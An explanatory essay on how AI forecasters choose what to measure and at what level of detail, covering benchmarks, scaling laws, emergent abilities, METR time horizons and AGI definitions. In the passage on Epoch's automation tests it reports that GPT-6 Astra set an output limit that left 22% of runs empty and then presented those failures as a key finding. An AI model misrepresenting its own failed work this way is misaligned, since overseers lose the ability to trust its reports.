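# Choosing what to measure and at what level of detail when forecasting AI progress

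## What a forecast of AI progress has to specify

AI forecasting means predicting how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and with what effects. AI companies, research groups, government bodies and competitive forecasters all do it, with methods that range from curves on a chart to written stories about the next few years. A forecast normally names a quantity or event and a date, and often a probability. The date gets most of the attention, but the choice of quantity or event determines what would count as the forecast coming true.

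Take a common expectation: AI will soon do most programming. Nobody could check that sentence as it stands, so a forecaster has to tighten it. Here are five ways to do so, with invented thresholds:

- The computation that goes into training the leading AI models will grow fivefold a year until the end of 2028.
- By the end of 2027 a model will solve 95% of SWE-Bench Pro, a test made up of realistic software engineering problems.
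- By the end of 2027 an AI will succeed, half the time, at software tasks that take a skilled person a month.
- Programmers with AI will finish a given piece of work in a third of the time they need without it.
- Firms will employ half as many programmers in 2028 as they did in 2026.

Some of this is close to what has already happened. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and abilities. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* (2026).

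Any of these five expectations can come true while another fails, even though they sound alike. Training computation can keep growing while scores stall, if each extra unit improves them less than it used to. A model can reach 95% on SWE-Bench Pro because its developer trained it on very similar problems, and still fail at a month-long project. An AI can finish month-long tasks in a test and still save a working programmer little time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses tasks with full instructions and automatic grading, while most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code. If cheaper software makes customers want more of it, firms can hire more programmers even when each works three times as fast. Programming jobs can also disappear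 in a recession in which AI played no part. Two people can disagree about whether AI will soon do most programming even if they agree on all five numbers.

### Observables and levels of description

In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi defines terms that help distinguish such versions. An observable is a variable, together with the set of values it may take and a statement of which feature of the world it stands for. In Floridi's example, Peter in Oxford and Ann in Rome each write down a number for a person's height, but Peter means feet and Ann means metres. They use the same variable with the same possible values but have different observables.

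Scores on AI tests can hide many more differences than that. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public record on 62 AI systems, describes a test result with an equation that, stripped of most of its subscripts, comes to

$$Y = h(\theta;\, b, v, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here *Y* is the score and θ is the model's unobserved underlying ability at the time of the test. The function *h* turns that ability into a score on version *v* of benchmark *b*, where a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. The score also depends on *p*, the prompting method or the software around the model, on *r*, the computation the model may spend on its answers, and on *j*, the judge or marking scheme. ε is noise. Costa uses the equation to keep track of what can affect a score and does not estimate anything from it. If *Y* goes up between two dates,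 the cause could be a better model, a larger *r* or a more lenient *j*.

In forecasting, an observable has to be a quantity or event that people can check by an agreed procedure. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the forecast was right. Floridi uses the term more broadly, to include observables that nobody measures, such as parts of a purely conceptual model.

Floridi defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. A wine taster describes a bottle by its colour, acidity and tannin, while a buyer describes the same bottle by maker, region, vintage and price. The taster's description is correct but no use for ordering wine. The equivalent in AI forecasting is the level of description, which is the set of observables used to state a forecast. Levels range from fine (whether a model answers one test question) to coarse (the growth of a whole economy).

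The level a forecaster chooses determines which questions the forecast can answer. A forecast stated in arithmetic operations contains no information about jobs, however accurate it is. Floridi also asks anyone who moves between levels to state how they are related. The relation is easy to state for a traffic light. A driver needs only red, amber and green, the engineer who builds the light needs wavelengths, and each colour name corresponds to a band of wavelengths. Nobody has a comparable way to convert benchmark scores into employment. Moving from one to the other without saying so is what Floridi calls an error of level-shifting.

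A poor choice of level can make an orderly process look random. Floridi imagines watching a chess game only along the files, the columns that run from one player to the other. A rook that moves along its file seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen at random. Watching along the ranks as well makes the ordinary game visible again. Similarly, someone who watched only AI companies' revenue would see jumps but not their causes, such as a new model or a price cut.

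### The ladder from chips to society

The observables that forecasters use fall roughly into levels, the lowest of which is inputs: chips, spending and training computation. The choice among inputs matters because they grow at different rates. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate for training computation. Chip sales are a loose guide to training at the leading companies because most AI computing power probably sits elsewhere, and, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand their own computing power faster than the world total. The sales figures are based on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

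A forecaster who wants to account for better algorithms as well as more computation can use effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains with five times as much computation as before, and its new algorithms need a third as much computation for the same result, its effective compute has risen fifteenfold.

The next measure is training loss, the size of a model's error in predicting its training text. Costa cites Pythia, a family of open models with snapshots saved throughout training, as an example of the data one would want. No comparable data is public for the leading models.

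Single benchmarks are easier to find, but they can saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's scores as 98% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, which leaves a successor almost no room to show improvement. Many benchmarks also have faults. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list eight reviews by Epoch AI: one benchmark was verified, three were graded "flawed", and four provided too little information for a verdict. Combined indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rely less on any one benchmark because they pool many into one number, although old scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch refits the ECI, according to Globaia, a website that charts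 it.

Higher-level measures use human time as the unit instead of marks. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. How much AI speeds up people's work is a separate quantity. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight hours.

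Adoption and revenue are the next level up. Epoch AI found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew more than ninefold over 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of mathematics preprints whose authors acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. The top level is effects on society, including on jobs, health, crime and growth.

| Level | One observable | Publisher and frequency | Main weakness |
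|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power of AI chips sold | Epoch AI, quarterly figures | Rests partly on estimates |
| Training loss | Loss of the Pythia models at saved snapshots | EleutherAI, a one-off release in 2023 | Leading companies keep theirs private |
| Single benchmark | Score on SWE-Bench Pro | AI companies, at model releases | Training to the test; saturation |
| Combined index | Best score on the ECI | Epoch AI, as new models arrive | Old scores shift |
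| Task length | 50% time horizon | METR, irregularly | Mostly software tasks |
| Speed-up of work | Time to a fixed result with a newer model | METR, one pilot in November 2026 | One task, two models |
| Adoption and revenue | Share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI | Epoch AI, occasionally | Depends on authors' candour |
| Effects on society | Share of US adults who suffer cyber incidents | Epoch AI with Ipsos, polls in June and September 2026 | Many causes besides AI |

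### Clean measurement against importance

People can measure the inputs to AI development precisely, but these inputs matter little in themselves. Epoch AI estimates that training computation grows fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Nobody has an estimate that precise for AI's effect on crime or employment, which is what most people want to know about. The polls on cyber incidents, for example, found no detectable rise after the launch of Claude Fable 5. This could be because AI helps criminals very little, because defences improved at the same time, or because the increase was too small for a poll to pick up.

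When forecasters can't measure a target directly, they usually use a proxy, an observable that stands in for it. Benchmark scores are the most popular proxy for useful ability, but they have risen much faster than AI's economic effects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) attribute this gap to how people make and use benchmarks. Designers often build them to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to compare models with human workers, and they favour tasks that are easy to mark. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to score well on them. So Hong, Burnham and Bye gave AI models tasks from Epoch's own work and marked the results as they would an employee's.

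The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but all of their work would have been sent back for revision or discarded. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models under test. Hong (2026) tested the newer models that top the ECI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and they also fell short of the employee standard. Making basic charts was the one task that met it. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Apparently, a proxy can rise for a long time with little change in who does the work, until a small further rise makes models good enough to use for a task.

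Clean measurement also requires access to the data. Training computation is well defined, but in Costa's sample the figure is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers do not release the model itself), including every closed system from 2026. Only seven systems in the sample have both a training computation figure and a METR time horizon, which is very little data for predicting time horizon from computation.

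Secrecy can also make it hard to tell whether a target event, the outcome a forecaster ultimately cares about, has happened. One such event is AI greatly speeding up AI research, and Anthropic's policy includes a test for it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the test is whether overall progress is running, or soon will run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the automation of research as a plausible cause. METR investigated from inside the company. But in the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted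 report, thinks the company has already crossed it.

Low rungs also produce results often, which lets forecasters check their calibration. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance come true. Someone who makes several predictions each quarter about chip sales and spending soon has dozens of results to check. But AI research will be automated at most once, so a forecaster who gave it a 70% chance would learn almost nothing from the outcome about whether 70% was the right number.

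### Four choices

To turn an expectation into a forecast, a forecaster has to choose a level, an event, a scale and a link to what matters. For example, a forecaster might predict that by the end of 2027, METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours, about a working month, for some public model.

The forecast measures progress by task length, which avoids the noise in employment figures but ties the forecast to METR's set of tasks. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 come from METR's time-horizon programme, so a fault in those tasks would affect most of the results.

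The event being forecast is METR's publication of a figure of 160 hours or more. In May 2026, however, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. The forecast could fail even if an AI had the ability by the deadline, because METR might not have tasks long enough to show it. The forecaster therefore needs a rule for what happens if METR changes its tasks or stops publishing. Costa would also have the forecaster specify the version of the test, the software around the model and the computation budget.

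A forecast also has to specify a scale, though this choice is easier to overlook. Moving from 16 hours to 32 and from 80 to 96 both add 16 hours, but the first doubles the horizon and the second increases it by a fifth. These are equal amounts of progress on a linear scale, but on a logarithmic scale the first is larger. The choice of scale therefore determines what a steady trend looks like and the year in which it reaches 160 hours.

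METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because its tasks suit a newcomer with little background, while most jobs involve other people and results that can't be scored automatically. A forecaster who cares about programmers' employment still has to explain how a 160-hour horizon on METR's tasks would lead to fewer programmers. The forecaster could predict the horizon correctly and still be wrong about its effect on employment.

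## Why some levels of description are easier to predict than others

An insurer can't say which of its million customers will crash next year, but it can estimate the total bill closely. Some totals in AI also follow a simple rule even though nobody can predict their parts. The parts can also be easier to predict than the whole, as when a model improves steadily at individual steps but suddenly starts finishing whole tasks.

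In the simplest cases, an overall score is easier to predict than individual results because averaging cancels out much of their variation. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 10,000 questions right, and its results are independent. Nobody can predict its result on a single question better than chance, but its overall score will fall within one percentage point of 50% about 95% of the time. But if the results on every pair of questions have a correlation of 0.04, the standard deviation of the overall score rises from half a point to about ten points, and adding more questions barely reduces it. A bug that sometimes cuts off all of a model's longer answers could produce a correlation like that.

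### When a coarse description works

Physicists have a more general answer from the study of gases. A microstate is the position and momentum of every molecule in a gas. A macrostate groups together all the microstates that share a few measurements, such as pressure, volume and temperature. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, try to explain why some groupings are better than others.

They start from whatever the observer can measure and wants to know. If past measurements improve the forecast even when the observer already has the present ones, then something is missing, and the observer should look for another variable. The search ends when the past has nothing left to add:

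$$\Pr(\text{future} \mid \text{present and past}) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid \text{present})$$

A process is Markov if, once its present state is known, its past doesn't help predict its future. Measuring an extra variable can sometimes give a description this property. For example, iron's response to a magnetic field depends on earlier fields, so the present field isn't enough to predict it. Once a physicist also measures how magnetised the iron already is, knowing the earlier fields doesn't improve the prediction.

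Shalizi and Moore point out that an observer could satisfy the condition trivially by putting every microstate into one category and predicting that the gas will still be in it tomorrow. The prediction would always be right but useless. So they also calculate how much of the information in a description helps predict the future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits. Over the next millisecond, 4.4 bits of new uncertainty come in, which leaves 28.9 bits, or 87%, that help with prediction. For a full description of the molecules, the share is only 50%, even though that forecast reaches just a nanosecond ahead.

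Coarser isn't automatically better, because lumping states together usually destroys the Markov property. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for coarse descriptions that work in the simplest systems they could find. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, here black or white, that all change colour at each step according to a fixed rule. In the 256 rules they studied, a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. Then they looked for a rule that would run the coarse row correctly on its own:

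$$P\,(f_A^{\,T}\, a) = f_B\,(P\, a)$$

Here *a* is the starting row, *P* is the summary that turns blocks into coarse cells, *f*<sub>A</sub> is the original rule and *f*<sub>B</sub> is the coarse one. Running the original rule for *T* steps and then summarising the result must give the same row as summarising first and running the coarse rule once. Israeli and Goldenfeld required this to hold exactly for every starting row.

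Researchers have found simpler, coarser descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata, which are rules for updating a row of black and white cells. Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is free. To follow the traffic jams, it's enough to know whether each pair of cells is empty, half full or full. Rule 146 looks random from cell to cell, but if you record only which blocks of three are completely black, you see black regions shrinking at a steady rate.

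Most summaries fail, though. With blocks of two cells and a black-or-white summary, Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded for only about a third of the rules. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so there is no general shortcut for predicting what it will do. The only fully predictable summary they found for it was trivial, recording that certain patterns never come back after the first few steps. They agree with Shalizi and Moore that the choice of level is only partly subjective. The observer chooses among the descriptions that work, but the system determines which ones work.

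### Testing AI quantities against the condition

An AI forecaster can apply the condition by asking how much any other fact would change their forecast of a quantity once they know its present value and usual growth rate.

Training computation is fairly easy to predict. A forecaster can estimate next year's figure from this year's and Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth, and knowing which company will train the largest model adds little. Over five years, the supply of chips, money and electricity matters more, so the forecaster would have to include those variables.

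A single benchmark score is a poor basis for a forecast. Two models could both score 60%, one because it fails the hardest questions and the other because it runs into an output limit, even though it could answer most of the questions. Raising the limit could take the second model to 90% in an afternoon, but the score doesn't distinguish the two. A forecaster would need to add the extra terms in Costa's equation, such as the prompting method and the computation budget.

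Some quantities are easy to predict but uninformative about AI progress. Scores on a saturated benchmark will be near 100% next year because they are near 100% now. National employment changes slowly, so last month's figure predicts this month's very well, but this is because most people keep their jobs from one month to the next, which has almost nothing to do with AI. A forecaster needs a quantity that is predictable and also changes as AI progresses.

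### Smooth loss and sudden scores

Training loss is the best-known case of a lawful coarse quantity in AI. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a very large amount of text. Around 2020 they established scaling laws, which relate the average to the size of the model, the amount of data and the computation. A simple version is

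$$L(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *c* and α are constants. If α were −0.1, a model with ten times as many parameters would have a loss about a fifth lower. Laws like this let companies train small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it. They cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies now put a lot of effort into later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

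Scores on particular tasks looked much less orderly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By their definition, nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If they were right, a forecaster could predict the next model's loss perfectly and still not know what it would be able to do.

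Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Plenty of tests give a mark only if every part of the answer is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For a task with 30 steps, that gives:

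| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 97% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 0.90 to 0.99 takes the model from failing almost every time to succeeding about three times out of four. A model that gets 80% of steps right (top row) will most likely score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, so it appears to have no ability.

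Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they marked whole answers right or wrong, the larger models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Schaeffer and colleagues also created an apparent jump on purpose, in image classifiers that improved gradually, by giving credit only for getting several images in a row right.

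The formula is approximate because mistakes within an answer are not independent. Schaeffer and colleagues also do not claim that real jumps never happen.

Even where they are right, someone who needs all 30 steps to be correct still experiences a jump, but a forecaster who had tracked accuracy on single steps could have predicted it. How much the jump matters depends on whether the user can find and fix errors. A model that gets 90% of steps right is already worth paying for if an accountant can find and correct the three wrong entries in a few minutes. If one wrong entry ruins the result and nobody can find it, the model is nearly worthless until its error rate is very low.

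### Replies to the mirage argument

Some critics object to the smoother measures themselves, such as the Brier score. This score adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares two models that ignore the question completely. If there are four options, each right equally often, a model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, and one that always puts 25% on each averages 0.75. The second score is half the first, even though both models ignore the question. A smoothly falling curve could therefore show a model learning to spread its probabilities before it learns the subject. The paper proposes instead that, even under continuous measures, some abilities stay at chance level until training loss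 falls below a threshold, and then improve.

Changing the measure doesn't always remove sudden improvements. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), they remain in modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and some translation tasks.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) combine parts of both sides' explanations. Researchers usually train one model of each size and draw a line through the results. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. The task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned the task and those that hadn't, with few in between. The share that had learned it rose gradually with model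 size. A researcher training one model per size would probably have seen a sudden jump, but a different seed could have moved the jump to another size or produced a smooth line.

The two clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation. They found the same pattern in language models answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers 80 times, and retrained it each time on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format, and others scored close to zero. A model three times the size learned the format every time.

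Nobody can afford to train a leading model 80 times, so it's hard to say how far this applies to leading models. If it does apply, the predictable quantity is the probability that a training run produces the ability. A company sees the result of only one run, so a forecaster could have the probability exactly right and still be surprised by whether the model has the ability.

### Why task scores are still hard to predict

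The 2023 paper recommended continuous measures to forecasters. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), by the same three researchers and others, found that this wasn't enough. It followed multiple-choice scores through each step used to calculate them, across five model families and twelve benchmarks.

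Calculating a multiple-choice score starts with the probability that the model assigns to the right answer among everything it could write. On the science benchmark ARC Challenge, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. The next stage compares the right answer with only the other listed options, and the share of questions with such a strong correlation dropped to about 40%. Turning the result into right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

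Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if the other 0.6 is split evenly among three wrong options, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets all of it. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict how much probability a larger model will give each wrong option, and the shifts in these probabilities don't cancel out over many questions.

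Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often task scores can be predicted from loss, using 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

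Small changes to the set-up also mattered. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues found that measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better. Both results fit the idea that loss is an incomplete description of a model. Two models with the same loss can go on to perform differently because they learned from different data.

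Average scores across many benchmarks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues report that Gadre's team found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks than when they looked at tasks one by one. That is a good reason to forecast a combined index such as the ECI, although the forecast won't show which tasks the improvement will come from.

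Work from 2026 has improved predictions, mostly by adding information or holding more variables constant. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss corresponds well to ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if the model's size and design change. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites similar work in which accuracy often follows a simple power law in training computation under controlled conditions. Forecasters rarely have such conditions when comparing models from competing companies, which constantly change their data and methods and publish little about either.

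*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve based on average loss. In Shalizi and Moore's terms, the history and the finer detail contained information that average loss leaves out. The network may also have done better partly because it doesn't assume a particular shape of curve.

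Filling in a missing score for an existing model is easier than predicting the scores of a future one. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's benchmark scores and estimated them from the rest. The median error was below 15% on 35 of 49 benchmarks. This method can save a lot of testing, but it requires some scores for the model in question, and a forecaster has none for next year's models.

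A forecasting method can perform much better on past results than on new ones. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave the language model Claude an AI system's name, some public facts about it and a few sample questions, and asked it to estimate the system's accuracy. On seven established benchmarks, the estimates explained 50 to 89% of the differences between systems. Those benchmarks and systems had come out before Claude's training data ended, so much of this success may have come from results in that data. On eight newer benchmarks, estimates made without sample questions ranked the systems little better than their release dates did.

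### Average scores and single cases

Even a perfect forecast of an AI's average performance may not help someone decide whether to trust it with a particular job. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, another's on the fog, and two more on both. The last two fail in no obvious pattern. Passengers could use the first system safely by staying off winding roads, but they wouldn't know which trips to avoid with the last two.

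The Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, measures this difference. Suppose each trip either succeeds or fails. Someone who knows only the average should forecast 62.5% for every trip, for an expected score of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so knowing the average barely helps. If winding roads fully explain the failures, someone who checks the route can score zero.

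*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a high jumper. You can't predict much about an athlete's next jump from an 85% success rate, because you don't know how high the bars were. But if you know the athlete can clear two metres, you can predict failure at three. Predicting an AI system's performance similarly requires measuring how demanding each task is as well as how often the system succeeds. This is harder than measuring the height of a bar, because tasks can be difficult in several ways at once.

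*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test by the researcher Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would get a question right. Researchers have also trained separate models, called assessors, to make these predictions. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark for AI systems paired with assessors, which have to predict success before the system sees the question. Shan and colleagues' method also makes predictions for single questions. In trial runs on hidden benchmarks, before it had seen any graded answers, its Brier score was roughly 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a constant 50% guess. This is an improvement, but it is far from enough to tell which answers to trust.

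The level of description also has to suit the forecast's time span. Israeli and Goldenfeld's traffic model can follow a jam for any length of time without tracking individual cars, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that long-range trends in AI tend to show up in large aggregates, such as total computation or energy use. But a company deciding whether to let an AI file a tax return this afternoon needs a fine-grained forecast over a very short time.

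### The endpoint and the path

A forecast can also be coarse about time, predicting where AI development will end up but not the order of events along the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, thinks the endpoint can be easier to foresee than the path. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks smooth trends are the best guide. The two debated this at length in 2021.

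Endpoints can be easier to predict than the paths to them when many paths lead to the same place. We can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing what shapes it will take, and that a beginner will lose to a chess champion without knowing the moves. Yudkowsky thinks AI is similar because intelligence far beyond the human level is physically possible, companies spend billions on making AI better at solving problems, and improving AI is itself a problem that a good enough AI can work on. If one method stalls, people will try another. He therefore considers it close to certain that AI beyond some threshold could go on to superintelligence, but leaves open how fast AI will progress before that. Steady trends in loss or economic output might give little warning, because nobody knows what loss corresponds to the threshold. Research on task scores gives some support to this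 last point.

The comparison with ice is weak because physicists can use a well-tested theory to predict what state the water will settle into, and nobody has an equivalent for a world with superintelligent AI. The claim that superintelligence is possible also needs much less evidence than the claim that it will probably destroy humanity this century, so a good argument for the first doesn't justify the same confidence in the second. And a prediction that something will eventually happen can't turn out wrong unless it includes a date.

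Christiano argues from incentives that big effects should follow smaller effects of the same kind. If an AI that almost works is worth money, someone will build and sell it before anyone has one that works well. Competitors also look for every easy improvement, so a single project is unlikely to find many unused ones at once. In 2018 Christiano applied this argument to the world economy, predicting that output would double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a one-year period. Trends are also useful because a forecaster can check them every few months and catch mistakes early. The main risk is following the wrong trend, because a curve can stay smooth until something it doesn't measure becomes important.

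Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be describing the same AI. In the 30-step task, accuracy on each step rises gradually, as Christiano would expect, while success on the whole task rises late and fast, as Yudkowsky would expect. Which view gives better warning depends largely on whether people can use work that is partly wrong. If programmers can cheaply repair an AI's mistakes, revenue and productivity will start to rise long before the AI can work alone. If the important advance is an AI that does research with nobody checking it, earlier versions might earn very little, and economic trends would show the change only after it had happened.

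Someone who follows Christiano should collect long series of frequent measurements that are closely tied to economic value, such as AI revenue, the price of a given level of performance and the speed-up of research. Someone who follows Yudkowsky has less use for these and should ask whether any obstacle remains between current AI and the threshold, for example whether AI systems can already find better training methods without human help.

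Some forecasts in physics also depend more on theory than on past measurements. Shalizi and Moore note that if someone measures the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas once a year, this year's readings don't help predict next year's fluctuations, because the molecules have long since mixed. A physicist can still predict the gas's average state from the theory of equilibrium, but more readings wouldn't improve that forecast. A forecast of AI's endpoint likewise depends mostly on the theory behind it, which makes it hard to test with data from the next few years. Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding near-term events on which they disagreed, and eventually settled on a bet about a mathematics contest.

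## Choosing an event and stating it so that it can be proved wrong

Public arguments about the future of AI usually centre on one large event, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). Two people who give different dates for AGI may disagree about how fast AI is improving, or they may have different events in mind. A forecaster has to pick an event worth predicting, and then write the prediction so that people who hoped for opposite outcomes will agree afterwards on whether it happened.

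### What the large targets require

The label AGI means very little without a definition. Lee (2026) gives a recent example in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone can grade such forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich ends the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define it. Benaich grades the report's predictions every year and counts one as correct only if all its conditions hold, but that rule doesn't help grade "AGI 2027" because it has no conditions.

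OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is better, but it doesn't specify what "most" means, or whether work counts once AI could do it or only once AI does it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight definitions of AGI and related ideas. Some compare AI with a typical worker and others with the best human experts. One divides human intelligence into ten areas, such as memory and reasoning, and adapts psychologists' tests to score AI on them. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, but nobody knows what would change in the world when a model scores 100%.

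High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the usual target in surveys of AI researchers, is stricter. It requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a single hard task, such as wiring a new house, is enough to delay it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used the same initials for an easier target, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

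Full automation of labour applies the same idea to occupations. It arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Transformative AI is instead defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Suppose the AI of 2027 would transform the economy over thirty years if progress stopped there, and the AI of 2029 would do it in three. The definition doesn't make clear which of them is transformative AI.

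The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, has the most carefully worded definition of AGI in this group.

| Target | What has to happen | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, in OpenAI's 2018 definition | Autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work | How to count work; cost |
| AGI, in LEAP's 2026 survey | AI beats the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Physical work |
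| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Whether anyone uses them |
| Full automation of labour | People could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply | Whether anyone builds or uses them |
| Transformative AI | AI causes a change as large as the industrial revolution | Which abilities cause it |

### 2047 and 2116

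The best evidence on how much these definitions matter is a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to every researcher they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

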